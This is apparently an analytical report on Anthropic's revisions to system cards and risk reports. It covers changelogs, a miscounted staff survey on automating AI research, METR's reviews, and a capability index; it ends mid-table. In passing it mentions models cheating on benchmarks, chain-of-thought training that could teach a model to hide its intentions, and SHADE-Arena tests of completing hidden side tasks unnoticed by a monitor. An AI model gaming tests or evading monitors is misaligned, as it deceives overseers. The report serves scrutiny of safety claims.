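The addendum also corrects the Opus 4 card's scores on one of Anthropic's biology tests. The test measures whether a model can design DNA that would both assemble into a dangerous virus and get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. In a footnote, Anthropic says the card showed the wrong scores on two of the test's criteria, numbers 1 and 4. The addendum has a corrected chart for all models.

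Four weeks later, when Anthropic fixed the cheating rates in the card, it added nothing to the changelog about the biology scores. The same changelog has a July entry for changing a semicolon to a comma. The caption of the biology chart still attributes a drop in the new models' scores on criterion 1 to the way they approach molecular biology techniques, which Anthropic was "still exploring". Some or all of that drop may have come from the error.

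The omission probably matters less for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. It released Sonnet 4 with the lighter Level 2 protections, partly because the model's biology results stayed below the levels that concerned the company. If the error made Sonnet 4 look less capable than it was, readers would want to know whether anybody had rechecked that decision. The corrected result may not have changed anything, since the test's threshold requires a design that both assembles and evades screening, and Anthropic reports in the card that no model managed both. Even in the corrected chart, Opus 4.1 was far from reliably meeting criteria 1 and 4.

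Some differences between the card and the addendum come from changes to the test rather than errors. In the card, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules. In the addendum the figure is 97.27%, because Anthropic had added topics, replaced some prompts and tested only in English. Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% on the new test. Its rate of harmful responses (1.24%) was 55% lower than Opus 4's on the same test (2.73%), but only 21% lower than the rate in the original card (1.57%). The first comparison is the fair one because it uses the same test for both models. Anthropic had no reason to revise this figure in the card, because 98.43% was still the right result for the old test.

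### Three copies of the Opus 4.6 card

Readers can check a changelog for omissions if they have the editions from before and after each entry. Three copies of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 are available, stored on 5 February, 11 February and 8 March 2026. The earliest has no changelog. The 11 February copy has entries for 6 and 10 February, and the 8 March copy adds entries for 17 February and 6 March.

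In the pages from the abstract to the explanation of the release decision, the changelog accounts for every difference in wording between the three copies. Anthropic renamed a test from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified", changed "model card" to "system card", reworded a commitment, and added a link to its newly published report on the model's sabotage risk. The tables of contents list the same sections, each starting one page later in the two newer copies because the changelog takes up a page. A table of contents wouldn't show an altered score, though, so confirming that the changelog is complete would also require comparing the other 200 or so pages, which contain nearly all of the results.

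The reworded commitment dates from the Opus 4.5 card, where Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The reports would meet the standard for its AI R&D-4 threshold, so the company wouldn't have to decide whether a borderline model had crossed that threshold. In the first edition of the Opus 4.6 card, the promise covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". On 10 February Anthropic inserted "frontier" before "models" and said in the changelog that the new text accurately mirrored the original commitment.

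The new text still lacks the word "clearly". The original wording let Anthropic skip the report for a model only slightly more capable than Opus 4.5, but the corrected wording doesn't, so the promise is now stricter than the one Anthropic had made. Omitting "frontier" also made it stricter, by extending it to any small, cheap model that outperforms Opus 4.5. Neither omission affected Opus 4.6, because Anthropic wrote a report on that model, but they could matter for a later one. Readers can only find the difference by checking the older card.

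Anthropic also corrected the score on MMMU-Pro, a test whose questions combine text and images, from 70.7% to 70.6%, without giving a reason. The original figure might have been a rounding or typing error. The difference is too small to affect any comparison.

The entries for 17 February and 6 March are much more informative. Anthropic had improved its software for detecting cheating, and the new version flagged solutions that the earlier one had missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the software flagged three more cases, and the score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the best score for a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the score for several agents working together fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

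Because the changelog includes case counts, readers can recompute the BrowseComp revisions. Out of 1,266 problems, the single-agent score fell from 1,063 correct answers to 1,060, which matches the three extra cases Anthropic reports. In the multi-agent runs, Anthropic flagged 11 cases, blocked the sources of the leaked answers, and ran those problems again. The agents solved eight of them legitimately, so the total fell by three, from 1,099 to 1,096, which gives the published 86.57%.

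Anthropic reran the 11 multi-agent cases but marked the three single-agent cases wrong without rerunning them. If it had also marked the 11 wrong, the multi-agent score would be 85.94%, and the advantage of using several agents would be 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning the problems is arguably fairer, since a model that came across a leaked answer might have solved the problem anyway. On that view, the single-agent score is slightly too low. Anthropic disclosed both methods. It also disclosed that it had rechecked only its best single-agent configuration, so the other results in the same chart may still include undetected cheating.

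### Charts, quotations and safeguards

Entries about charts and text are harder to check than entries about single numbers, because Anthropic rarely includes the old content. For example, a changelog entry from 24 November in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers a chart of results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. The original chart showed scores on the public test set, which anyone can download. Anthropic replaced them with scores on puzzles that the benchmark's organizers keep semi-private, but didn't list the old scores.

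In the same entry, Anthropic corrected its statement that it had trained the model only on the benchmark's public training puzzles. It had drawn the training data from a mix of those and the public test puzzles, which may have inflated the scores in the old chart. Anthropic adds that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, on which it did not train, but that can't be true of the old chart if it showed public test scores. Anthropic may mean only the numbers in the revised edition, or those in the card's text. A reader would need the original chart to see how far its scores were from the semi-private ones.

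The Opus 4.5 changelog also records additions. On 24 November Anthropic added a section on WebArena, a test of using websites. On 5 December it added a paragraph clarifying that it still doesn't train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This matters for safety because training on this reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. Somebody who downloaded the card in November might reasonably conclude that Anthropic hadn't said whether it trains on this reasoning.

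Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and its changelog is dated the next day. Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. The quotation was in a section where staff present examples of the model's character, so the mistake had little bearing on safety. Anthropic also renamed an internal capability index to distinguish it from a public one.

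Another entry in the Mythos changelog covers an assessment of the model's welfare by Eleos AI Research, an independent group. Anthropic corrected its account of the findings to match the latest version of the group's report. The entry doesn't include the old or new findings, so readers would need two editions of each document to tell whether Eleos changed its mind, fixed a mistake of its own, or objected to how Anthropic had summarized an earlier draft.

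The most extensive rewrite came in June 2026, in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave Fable 5, the version for general use, additional classifiers, programs that detect requests on restricted topics. Some of them detect attempts to develop frontier language models. Within days of release, Anthropic changed how it handles requests that these classifiers detect, and on 11 June it updated the card to match. In its apps, Anthropic now passes such requests to its most recent Opus model and tells the user.

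The changelog doesn't explain what the safeguard did before, but the edits it lists give some clues. Anthropic deleted the word "further" from one passage to make clear that this safeguard was no longer different in nature from the others. It removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard as no longer relevant. It kept a discussion of the earlier safeguard's implications for model welfare, but marked it as referring to the old version.

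Here the product changed, and the old description was presumably accurate when Anthropic wrote it. Readers face a different problem, because they need to know which safeguards were active during each test of Fable 5. The changelog mentions no new test runs. The change probably had little effect on most results, because the classifiers target narrow activities such as designing infrastructure for training large models. The missing footnote matters more because it was about alignment, and readers of the new edition can't judge whether it qualified any of the card's findings.

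Anthropic also corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections. With the old labels, readers would have attributed the results to Mythos, the version without Fable's extra safeguards.

### What the entries include

The table classifies the main entries. "Measured again" here also covers regrading old answers.

| Card and revision | Kind of revision | Old content given? | Reason given? | Related conclusion updated? |
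|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, cheating with the anti-cheating prompt | Error corrected | Yes | Only that there was an error | No, the old caption remains |
| Opus 4, cheating with minimal instructions | Measured again | No | Larger sample | No, the old caption remains |
| Opus 4.5, ARC-AGI-1 chart | Different test set | No | No | None mentioned |
| Opus 4.5, training data | Error corrected | Yes | No | Note on which puzzles the model had not seen |
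| Opus 4.6, MMMU-Pro | Error corrected | Yes | No | None mentioned |
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp | Measured again | Yes | Better detection of cheating | None mentioned |
| Opus 4.6, commitment on risk reports | Wording corrected | Yes | To match the earlier card | Not applicable |
| Mythos Preview, quotation | Removed | No | Wrong model | None mentioned |
| Mythos Preview, Eleos findings | Outside findings updated | No | Newer version of the report | Findings changed, without details |
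| Fable 5, safeguard | Safeguard changed | In part | No | Yes, in several sections |

Anthropic usually gives the old value when it changes a single number, and usually omits the old version when it changes a chart or a passage of text. This may be for convenience, because "70.7% → 70.6%" fits on one line and a chart doesn't. But the omitted material includes the two things readers would most want to see: the ARC-AGI-1 scores that training may have inflated and the first version of the Fable 5 safeguard.

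Anthropic is less consistent about updating the rest of a document after a correction. In the Fable 5 card, it updated several sections to reflect the changed safeguard. In the Opus 4 card, it replaced four numbers but failed to update the paragraph directly below them. The small changes to the Opus 4.6 scores required almost no new conclusions, so they don't show which practice is normal.

### Finding the older editions

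Anthropic stores editions of a card as separate PDF files on its own server and doesn't necessarily delete an old file when it adds a new one. The May 2025 edition of the Opus 4 card is still there, as are the three copies of the Opus 4.6 card. Anyone with a file's address can open it, but the addresses are long strings of letters and digits without a date or a model name, so nobody could guess one.

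None of the changelogs in the PDFs links to the card's previous edition. The format of Anthropic's marked-up comparisons of its Responsible Scaling Policy would suit system cards too. Somebody outside the company has converted the June edition of the Fable 5 card into a web page. That makes the text easier to search and compare, but a reader has to trust that the conversion is accurate.

Links in other documents can also lead to old editions. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 addendum, published in August 2025, links to the stored file of the May edition for details of its methods. That file has no changelog and still lists Opus 4's cheating rate as only 5%.

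## Anthropic's risk reports: a staff survey and METR's paired reviews

Most of the corrections in Anthropic's system cards concern test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also relies on a survey of sixteen employees, which is harder to check. The report, Anthropic's first under version 3 of its policy, rates four catastrophic risks. One is that AI models will automate so much research and development (R&D), especially in AI itself, that the speed of progress upsets the balance of power between countries or lets models with dangerous goals do great harm. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to automate such research.

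METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' arguments about risk, examined that part of the report and found that Anthropic had miscounted one answer. METR also found that the survey would be weak evidence even with the right count.

### From sixteen answers to "none of the participants"

Anthropic had planned to use benchmarks to rule out dangerous research ability. If a model scored below a set level, the company could conclude that it couldn't yet match an entry-level researcher. But Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one internal set of research tasks, above the rule-out level of 0.6, and came close to the maximum on most tasks in another set. Anthropic explained in the system card that it had therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and on the staff survey.

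In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model as an agent). Eleven people chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then messaged those five directly. According to the system card, they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection.

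The result became simpler as it passed from one document to the next.

| Document | Account of the survey |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 system card, February | Five people first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up with them |
| Sabotage risk report, 11 February version | 0 of 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher |
| Risk report, late February | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
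| METR's review of the sabotage report, March | All five changed their answers to negative ones |
| METR's review of the risk report, May | Fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one never directly answered |

The last row comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had told METR in private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, because this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well be right, but it had counted a missing answer as negative, so the supportable count is fifteen of sixteen.

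An outsider could have traced part of this from the public documents, but not the missing answer. The risk report's summary of the survey omits the five people and the follow-up, but it refers readers to the system card, which mentions both. METR also missed the answer at first. When it wrote its March review, it had no detailed description of the follow-up, and it complained about that at the time.

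Anthropic also used the survey for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The questionnaire was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a capability level in the older version of the policy, and asked about entry-level researchers. In the risk report, written under the new version, Anthropic used the answers to support the broader claim that the model couldn't automate all of AI research. This is reasonable, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't automate the whole field either, but the argument only works while models fall short of a junior researcher.

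### Why "unlikely" could mean 1% or 49%

The lowest option on the questionnaire, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same option as one who thought it was 49%. METR considered this a significant issue because Anthropic was using the answers to support a rating of "very low". Asking more people wouldn't have helped, because even if a thousand employees all ticked "unlikely", their average estimate could be anywhere below 50%.

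The follow-up settled little, as a rough calculation shows. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50% and "already possible" means 100%, the average belief across the sixteen original answers could be anywhere from 22% to 66%. After the follow-up, with fifteen people below 50% and one unknown, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 53%. The number of people who disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion fell from five to at most one, but the two ranges overlap for more than half their width.

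METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would have let the same sixteen employees give Anthropic evidence of a low probability, if they believed it was low.

The small sample also matters, although METR rated it a minor issue. If the fifteen who answered were a random sample of similar staff, the Wilson interval for 0 of 15 would still be consistent with up to about 20% of such staff disagreeing. For the original answers, 5 of 16, the interval runs from 14% to 56%. Anthropic didn't draw the sample at random, though. It deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models. That probably made the group more representative, but METR wanted to know how long each person had used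 the model and with what access. Some respondents had based their views partly on earlier snapshots.

### METR's other objections

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the survey result could only move toward lower risk. If five of sixteen people misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have misunderstood it too. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. It rated this concern as minor because it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it never saw the actual messages.

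The questionnaire's wording may have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this label could lead people to understate what the model could do, and recommended neutral wording.

METR doubted whether such a survey could work at all. Running randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it skeptical that people can judge the effect on their own work. It was even more skeptical that they could predict the best performance anyone could get from a model they had barely used.

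In the risk report, Anthropic also left out the word "modest", which the questionnaire had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding. Without it, the result sounds slightly more reassuring than it was, because someone could doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still expect large ones to be.

METR also raised two objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but partial automation could also be dangerous. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while humans only chose the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously. Second, Anthropic assumed that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, so it used AI research as an early proxy for them. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted an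 explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the model had been on sale for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of science. The three months in the survey question had also passed by the time METR published, so it no longer had to rely on a forecast. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the report, which was all that readers had in February apart from the system card.

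METR's disagreement about the evidence deserves more weight than its agreement with the rating. The rating for Opus 4.6 turned out to be defensible, but Anthropic's method would have produced the same rating even if half of its staff had privately put the chance at 45%.

### Two reviews of the same report

METR published two versions of its review on 8 May 2026. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and the update covers the report as METR expected it to look after Anthropic responded to the criticism. In its announcement, METR (2026) advised people to read the original.

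The two versions differ in two places. METR removed its objection to the miscount, which it had rated as significant, because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one person never directly answered. It also removed its objection to the missing "modest" because it expected Anthropic to add the word. An appendix to the updated review reprints both objections in full, with the reasons for removing them, so someone who reads only that version can still find out that Anthropic miscounted.

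Readers would have to read to the end, however. In the executive summary of its original review, METR listed a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version of that summary, METR reported no issues with the presentation but explained in a footnote that this assumed a future revision, in effect approving a correction before anyone could read it.

METR developed this arrangement two months earlier, for Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of the people using it. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR sent back its first review on 25 February, Anthropic revised the report, and METR received the new version on 3 March. The next day, METR submitted reviews of both versions to Anthropic for clearance.

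The list of differences is longer here. METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already resolved, and it reprinted all nine. METR (2026) again recommended the review of the earlier version. This time it had seen the revised text, whereas for the risk report in May it could only describe changes it anticipated.

More commonly, a reviewer sends comments privately, the developer fixes the report, and the reviewer publishes a review of the revised version. The final report may be just as good, but outsiders can't tell which claims the developer would have made if nobody had checked. With paired reviews, they can see what the criticism changed, even if the developer overwrites the original report.

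### Redacted text and Anthropic's veto

METR could check more than other outsiders because Anthropic gave it material that the public doesn't have. Anthropic had already shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic promised to ask every reviewer who saw the redacted text whether the redactions were appropriate.

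That report had five redacted passages, and METR read all of them. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also found that the public-safety label should have mentioned operational security as well. METR thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. It judged that disclosing all five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

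The February risk report left out the important R&D material altogether, so METR had no particular redactions to assess in that part. Anthropic gave METR a supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up, some results from monitoring the pace of its own research, and an internal review of the report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have left this material out, so its favorable view of the redactions in the sabotage report doesn't extend to the survey.

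Private access can also reveal problems with published results. While METR was reviewing the sabotage report, Anthropic told it that there were methodological problems in the experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Anthropic added that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse on the test than reported. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model, because the error had made it look more dangerous, but the error also led METR to expect more uncaught mistakes in the other experiments. The system card's changelog has no entry about SHADE-Arena up to 6 March.

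In return for access, METR accepted limits on what it could publish. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked each review for sensitive information. METR could disclose whether this had led to redactions, and it reported none in the May review. In the March review, METR had reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6.

Anthropic could also have vetoed either review. It let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would have noticed if a review never appeared. METR described the process as a pilot and wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. The veto doesn't seem to have kept criticism out, since METR published the miscount and its view that the evidence was inadequate. But readers can't know whether METR would have written more bluntly without the veto.

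METR has since tried reviewing several companies together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the dangers of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a sentence stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but they learn which conclusions might depend on information they can't see.

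### Whether Anthropic corrected the February report

There is no sign of a corrected edition of the February report. A copy stored on 26 February has the sentence about "none of the participants" and no changelog. METR's original review treats the sentence as still in place on 27 April. In a 13 May copy of its announcement (2026), METR still expects the revision. Anthropic may have changed the file later. The lack of a further METR review doesn't rule this out, because METR had promised one only if the changes materially affected its opinions.

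Anthropic puts changelogs in some of its risk documents. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April and has a changelog dated 10 April. One entry clarifies that testers attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. A similar entry would have been enough to correct the survey result.

In its next report, from August, Anthropic retroactively changed one of February's risk ratings from "very low" to "low", as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He finds the change in section 4.6.1, part of the section on chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same section that contractors had used its models for eleven months, until April 2026, without the filters meant to block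 help with such weapons. This probably explains the new rating, because in February the company had listed those filters among its main protections. The February report still doesn't mention that Anthropic has changed the rating.

### The Mythos productivity survey

In April 2026 Anthropic reported another staff survey, this one about productivity, in the system card for Mythos Preview. In the February survey, employees had estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. For Mythos Preview the figure was about fourfold.

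The AI safety organization Redwood Research examined what this number meant in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It suggested that the most natural reading is that Anthropic would get as much done without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. A weaker reading is that AI is worth as much as a fourfold increase in staff. Another is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is much weaker because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood guessed that the figure under the first reading was about 1.55, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

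The difference affects whether Anthropic was near its own danger threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Redwood used a simple model to estimate how much faster AI progress becomes when staff work faster. If employees work s times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, research speeds up by a factor of about s^0.55, because they spend more of their time waiting for experiments. In the model, research accounts for about two thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. A fourfold speed-up of staff then makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the threshold. Progress doubles when staff work about 5.3 times as fast.

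Anthropic had claimed a much larger margin, estimating that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood was very skeptical, and its conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact exponent. It considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range progress doubles when staff work between 3.7 and 21 times as fast. Even 21 is about half of Anthropic's figure. But this comparison assumes that the survey measured how much faster people worked. If the fourfold gain was only a loose impression, Anthropic could be right that the survey figure would reach 40 before progress doubled.

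Redwood therefore asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. If the company put little faith in the survey, Redwood wanted it to say so or leave the survey out. Redwood also asked for the considered views of the company and of named leaders, using a precise definition of productivity, and suggested that a third party run such surveys at several AI companies. These requests are modest, given that METR had already found serious problems in the February survey once it could read the questions, and that in April outsiders had almost no other direct evidence of how much Mythos Preview was speeding up AI research.

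### What changed in the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The two reports are hard to compare because Anthropic reorganized the risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes the August report as having three threat models instead of four. Anthropic merged the threat models for the two kinds of chemical and biological weapons and replaced "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

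The most prominent change was in the misalignment rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it rose from "very low" to "low", and that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The February rating for sabotage was "very low but not negligible", so the increase was slightly smaller than Axios' wording suggests. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had chosen "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and leaned towards "medium".

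For automated R&D, readers can't be sure which February rating to compare with the August one. In February Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its summary table and overall assessment, but "low for the time being" elsewhere in the same section. METR treated these as separate claims. It agreed that the risk was very low but was unsure whether the model's limitations were enough to show even that it was low.

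The evidence on automated R&D changed more than the ratings did. The August column below relies mainly on Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | Could a model replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers? |
| Staff opinion | Survey of sixteen, "none of the participants" | Substantial numbers of engineers think models could replace junior staff within several months |
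| Research tests | Hard coding problems and two internal suites | CoBench, based on past problems at Anthropic |
| Pace of progress | Roughly steady, with low confidence | Faster because of AI, but not doubled |
| Other fields | AI research as a proxy | Brief checks, including interviews |

The first two rows show a change in Anthropic's argument. In February the company could argue that its model fell short of even a junior researcher. By August some staff thought models might soon reach that level, and the company argued instead that models couldn't replace everyone, especially senior researchers. Both arguments may be correct, but the second has a much smaller margin of safety. February's count of "none" can't be compared directly with an August figure, because Mowshowitz's account doesn't give the number of engineers who think junior staff are replaceable.

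CoBench replaces tests that had become too easy. In it, Anthropic gives a model problems that Anthropic staff have already solved and checks whether the model can identify the root cause. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%.

Those percentages depend heavily on how Anthropic chose the problems, because it left out the ones that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If the omitted problems made up half of the original set and Model 2 could solve all of them, Model 2 would have scored 81% on the full set, and the 85% mark would have to be higher too. The selection also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, so its lead over Mythos 5 might have been larger on the full set. If a later edition of the test excluded the problems Model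 2 solves, every score would fall again, and readers would need both sets of problems to follow progress between reports.

Anthropic kept reporting evidence on the pace of progress but changed how it measured it. In February it estimated how much extra computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one, and in August it used its internal capability index. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of the Mythos survey, that staff really were four times faster, because by Redwood's formula this would already have more than doubled the speed of research. The two figures are compatible if Anthropic meant overall AI progress.

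Anthropic's checks on other fields partly address METR's objection about the proxy. Anthropic looked at robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons and several other technologies, and mostly found that AI had done little to speed them up so far. But the evidence is thin, and the estimate that AI has sped up robotics by 10% comes from a single interview.

The threshold wording also changed. In February Anthropic compared its models with a description from its industry-wide recommendations, in which AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams. In August the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, relative to the period before AI contributed, caused by the automation of AI research. This is easier to measure in principle, and it covers the partial automation that METR was worried about. But Anthropic must now show both the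 size and the cause of any speed-up, and so must a reader who disputes the finding.

Anthropic also described the doubling as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the danger had arrived. In the scenario it fears most, advances in AI research speed up further research, producing gains within a year equivalent to a thousand to ten billion times more computing power. A doubling does look like an early sign by comparison, but the description makes crossing the threshold sound less serious, and Anthropic published it while reporting that its research was already accelerating.

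The revised threshold for novel biological weapons focuses on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring other routes to such a weapon. He no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects Anthropic to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed one even if it hasn't. If he is right, checking a model against the exact wording won't reliably predict what Anthropic does.

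Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz wrote. An external reviewer could ask Anthropic how it worded its questions to the engineers and how many engineers thought junior staff could be replaced.

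## Anthropic's internal capability index, refitted with each model

Anthropic claims that AI has not doubled the pace of its research, and part of its evidence is an index that reduces each model's test results to one number. The index is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI publishes for models from many developers. Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. When Anthropic adds a model, it recalculates the scores of the others too, so a model can have different scores in different cards.

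### How the index works

Developers rarely run every test on every model. Few people run the newest tests on old models, and running easy tests on new models wastes money. Averaging the available scores would therefore favor models that were given easier tests.

Item response theory, a method from exam grading, avoids this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In its common two-parameter form, a model with ability C should score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a test with difficulty D, where a is how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the available scores and ignores missing ones. Two models with no tests in common can still be placed on the same scale if a third model shares some tests with each.

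Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 155 should score 73%. The test is much less informative about stronger models. A model at 165 should score 95% and one at 170 should score 98%, so five points of ability change the result by only three percentage points.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. This fixes the scale's position but not the size of a point, and Anthropic doesn't mention a second fixed model that would set the size.

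For the first edition, Anthropic fitted the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It counts a model with written-out reasoning and the same model without it as two models. Only a few tests and models connect the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns readers not to compare its scores with Epoch's.

### The bend at Mythos Preview

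To measure how fast the index is rising, Anthropic plots it against time, using only the best configuration of each model that set a new high score. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace stayed the same, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

The ratio of the two slopes doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary zero or unit, because shifting the scale changes neither slope and stretching it multiplies both by the same factor. Using the ratio to compare rates of progress does assume that a point gained at 155 is as much progress as a point gained at 135. This assumption comes from the shape of the formula, and nobody has measured whether it holds.

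Anthropic reported a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 for Mythos Preview, depending on the breakpoint. The slopes appear only in a chart legend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the method, transcribes the legend.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
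| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Dividing the slopes gives the first two ratios exactly and 4.29 for the third, which is close enough given the rounding. The published range is therefore right for these slopes, and it extends from below to above the doubling that Anthropic treats as its danger threshold.

The highest ratio depends on a period of only 61 days, between Anthropic's announcements of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the ratio would have been about 2.9. It is also hard to distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration with this method, because a jump between two releases looks like a steeper slope until there are enough later models.

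The trend changed in the next card, for Opus 4.7, which was announced nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. The earlier slope for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint was 15.7, though it should describe the same line. Mythos Preview is the only model after that breakpoint, and the line after the breakpoint can always pass exactly through a single model, so adding Mythos Preview shouldn't make the line before the breakpoint steeper. Anthropic must have changed the scores or the choice of models.

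The size of the jump also seems to have changed. The first card's slopes differ by 51.7 points a year, which over 61 days puts Mythos Preview about 8.6 points above the old trend. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic put it 5.8 points above. With the new figures, the ratio for the Opus 4.6 breakpoint would be about 3.6 instead of 4.3. These rough estimates assume that the two lines meet at the breakpoint and that Anthropic dates models by their announcement. They suggest that the jump shrank by a third in nine days. Anthropic kept referring to the original ratios.

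### What each card discloses

The table covers six cards from April to September 2026. It leaves out Sonnet 5, which Anthropic judged not to advance its capability frontier.

| Card | Scores in the text | Benchmarks used for each score | Trend slope in the text | Slope ratio | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
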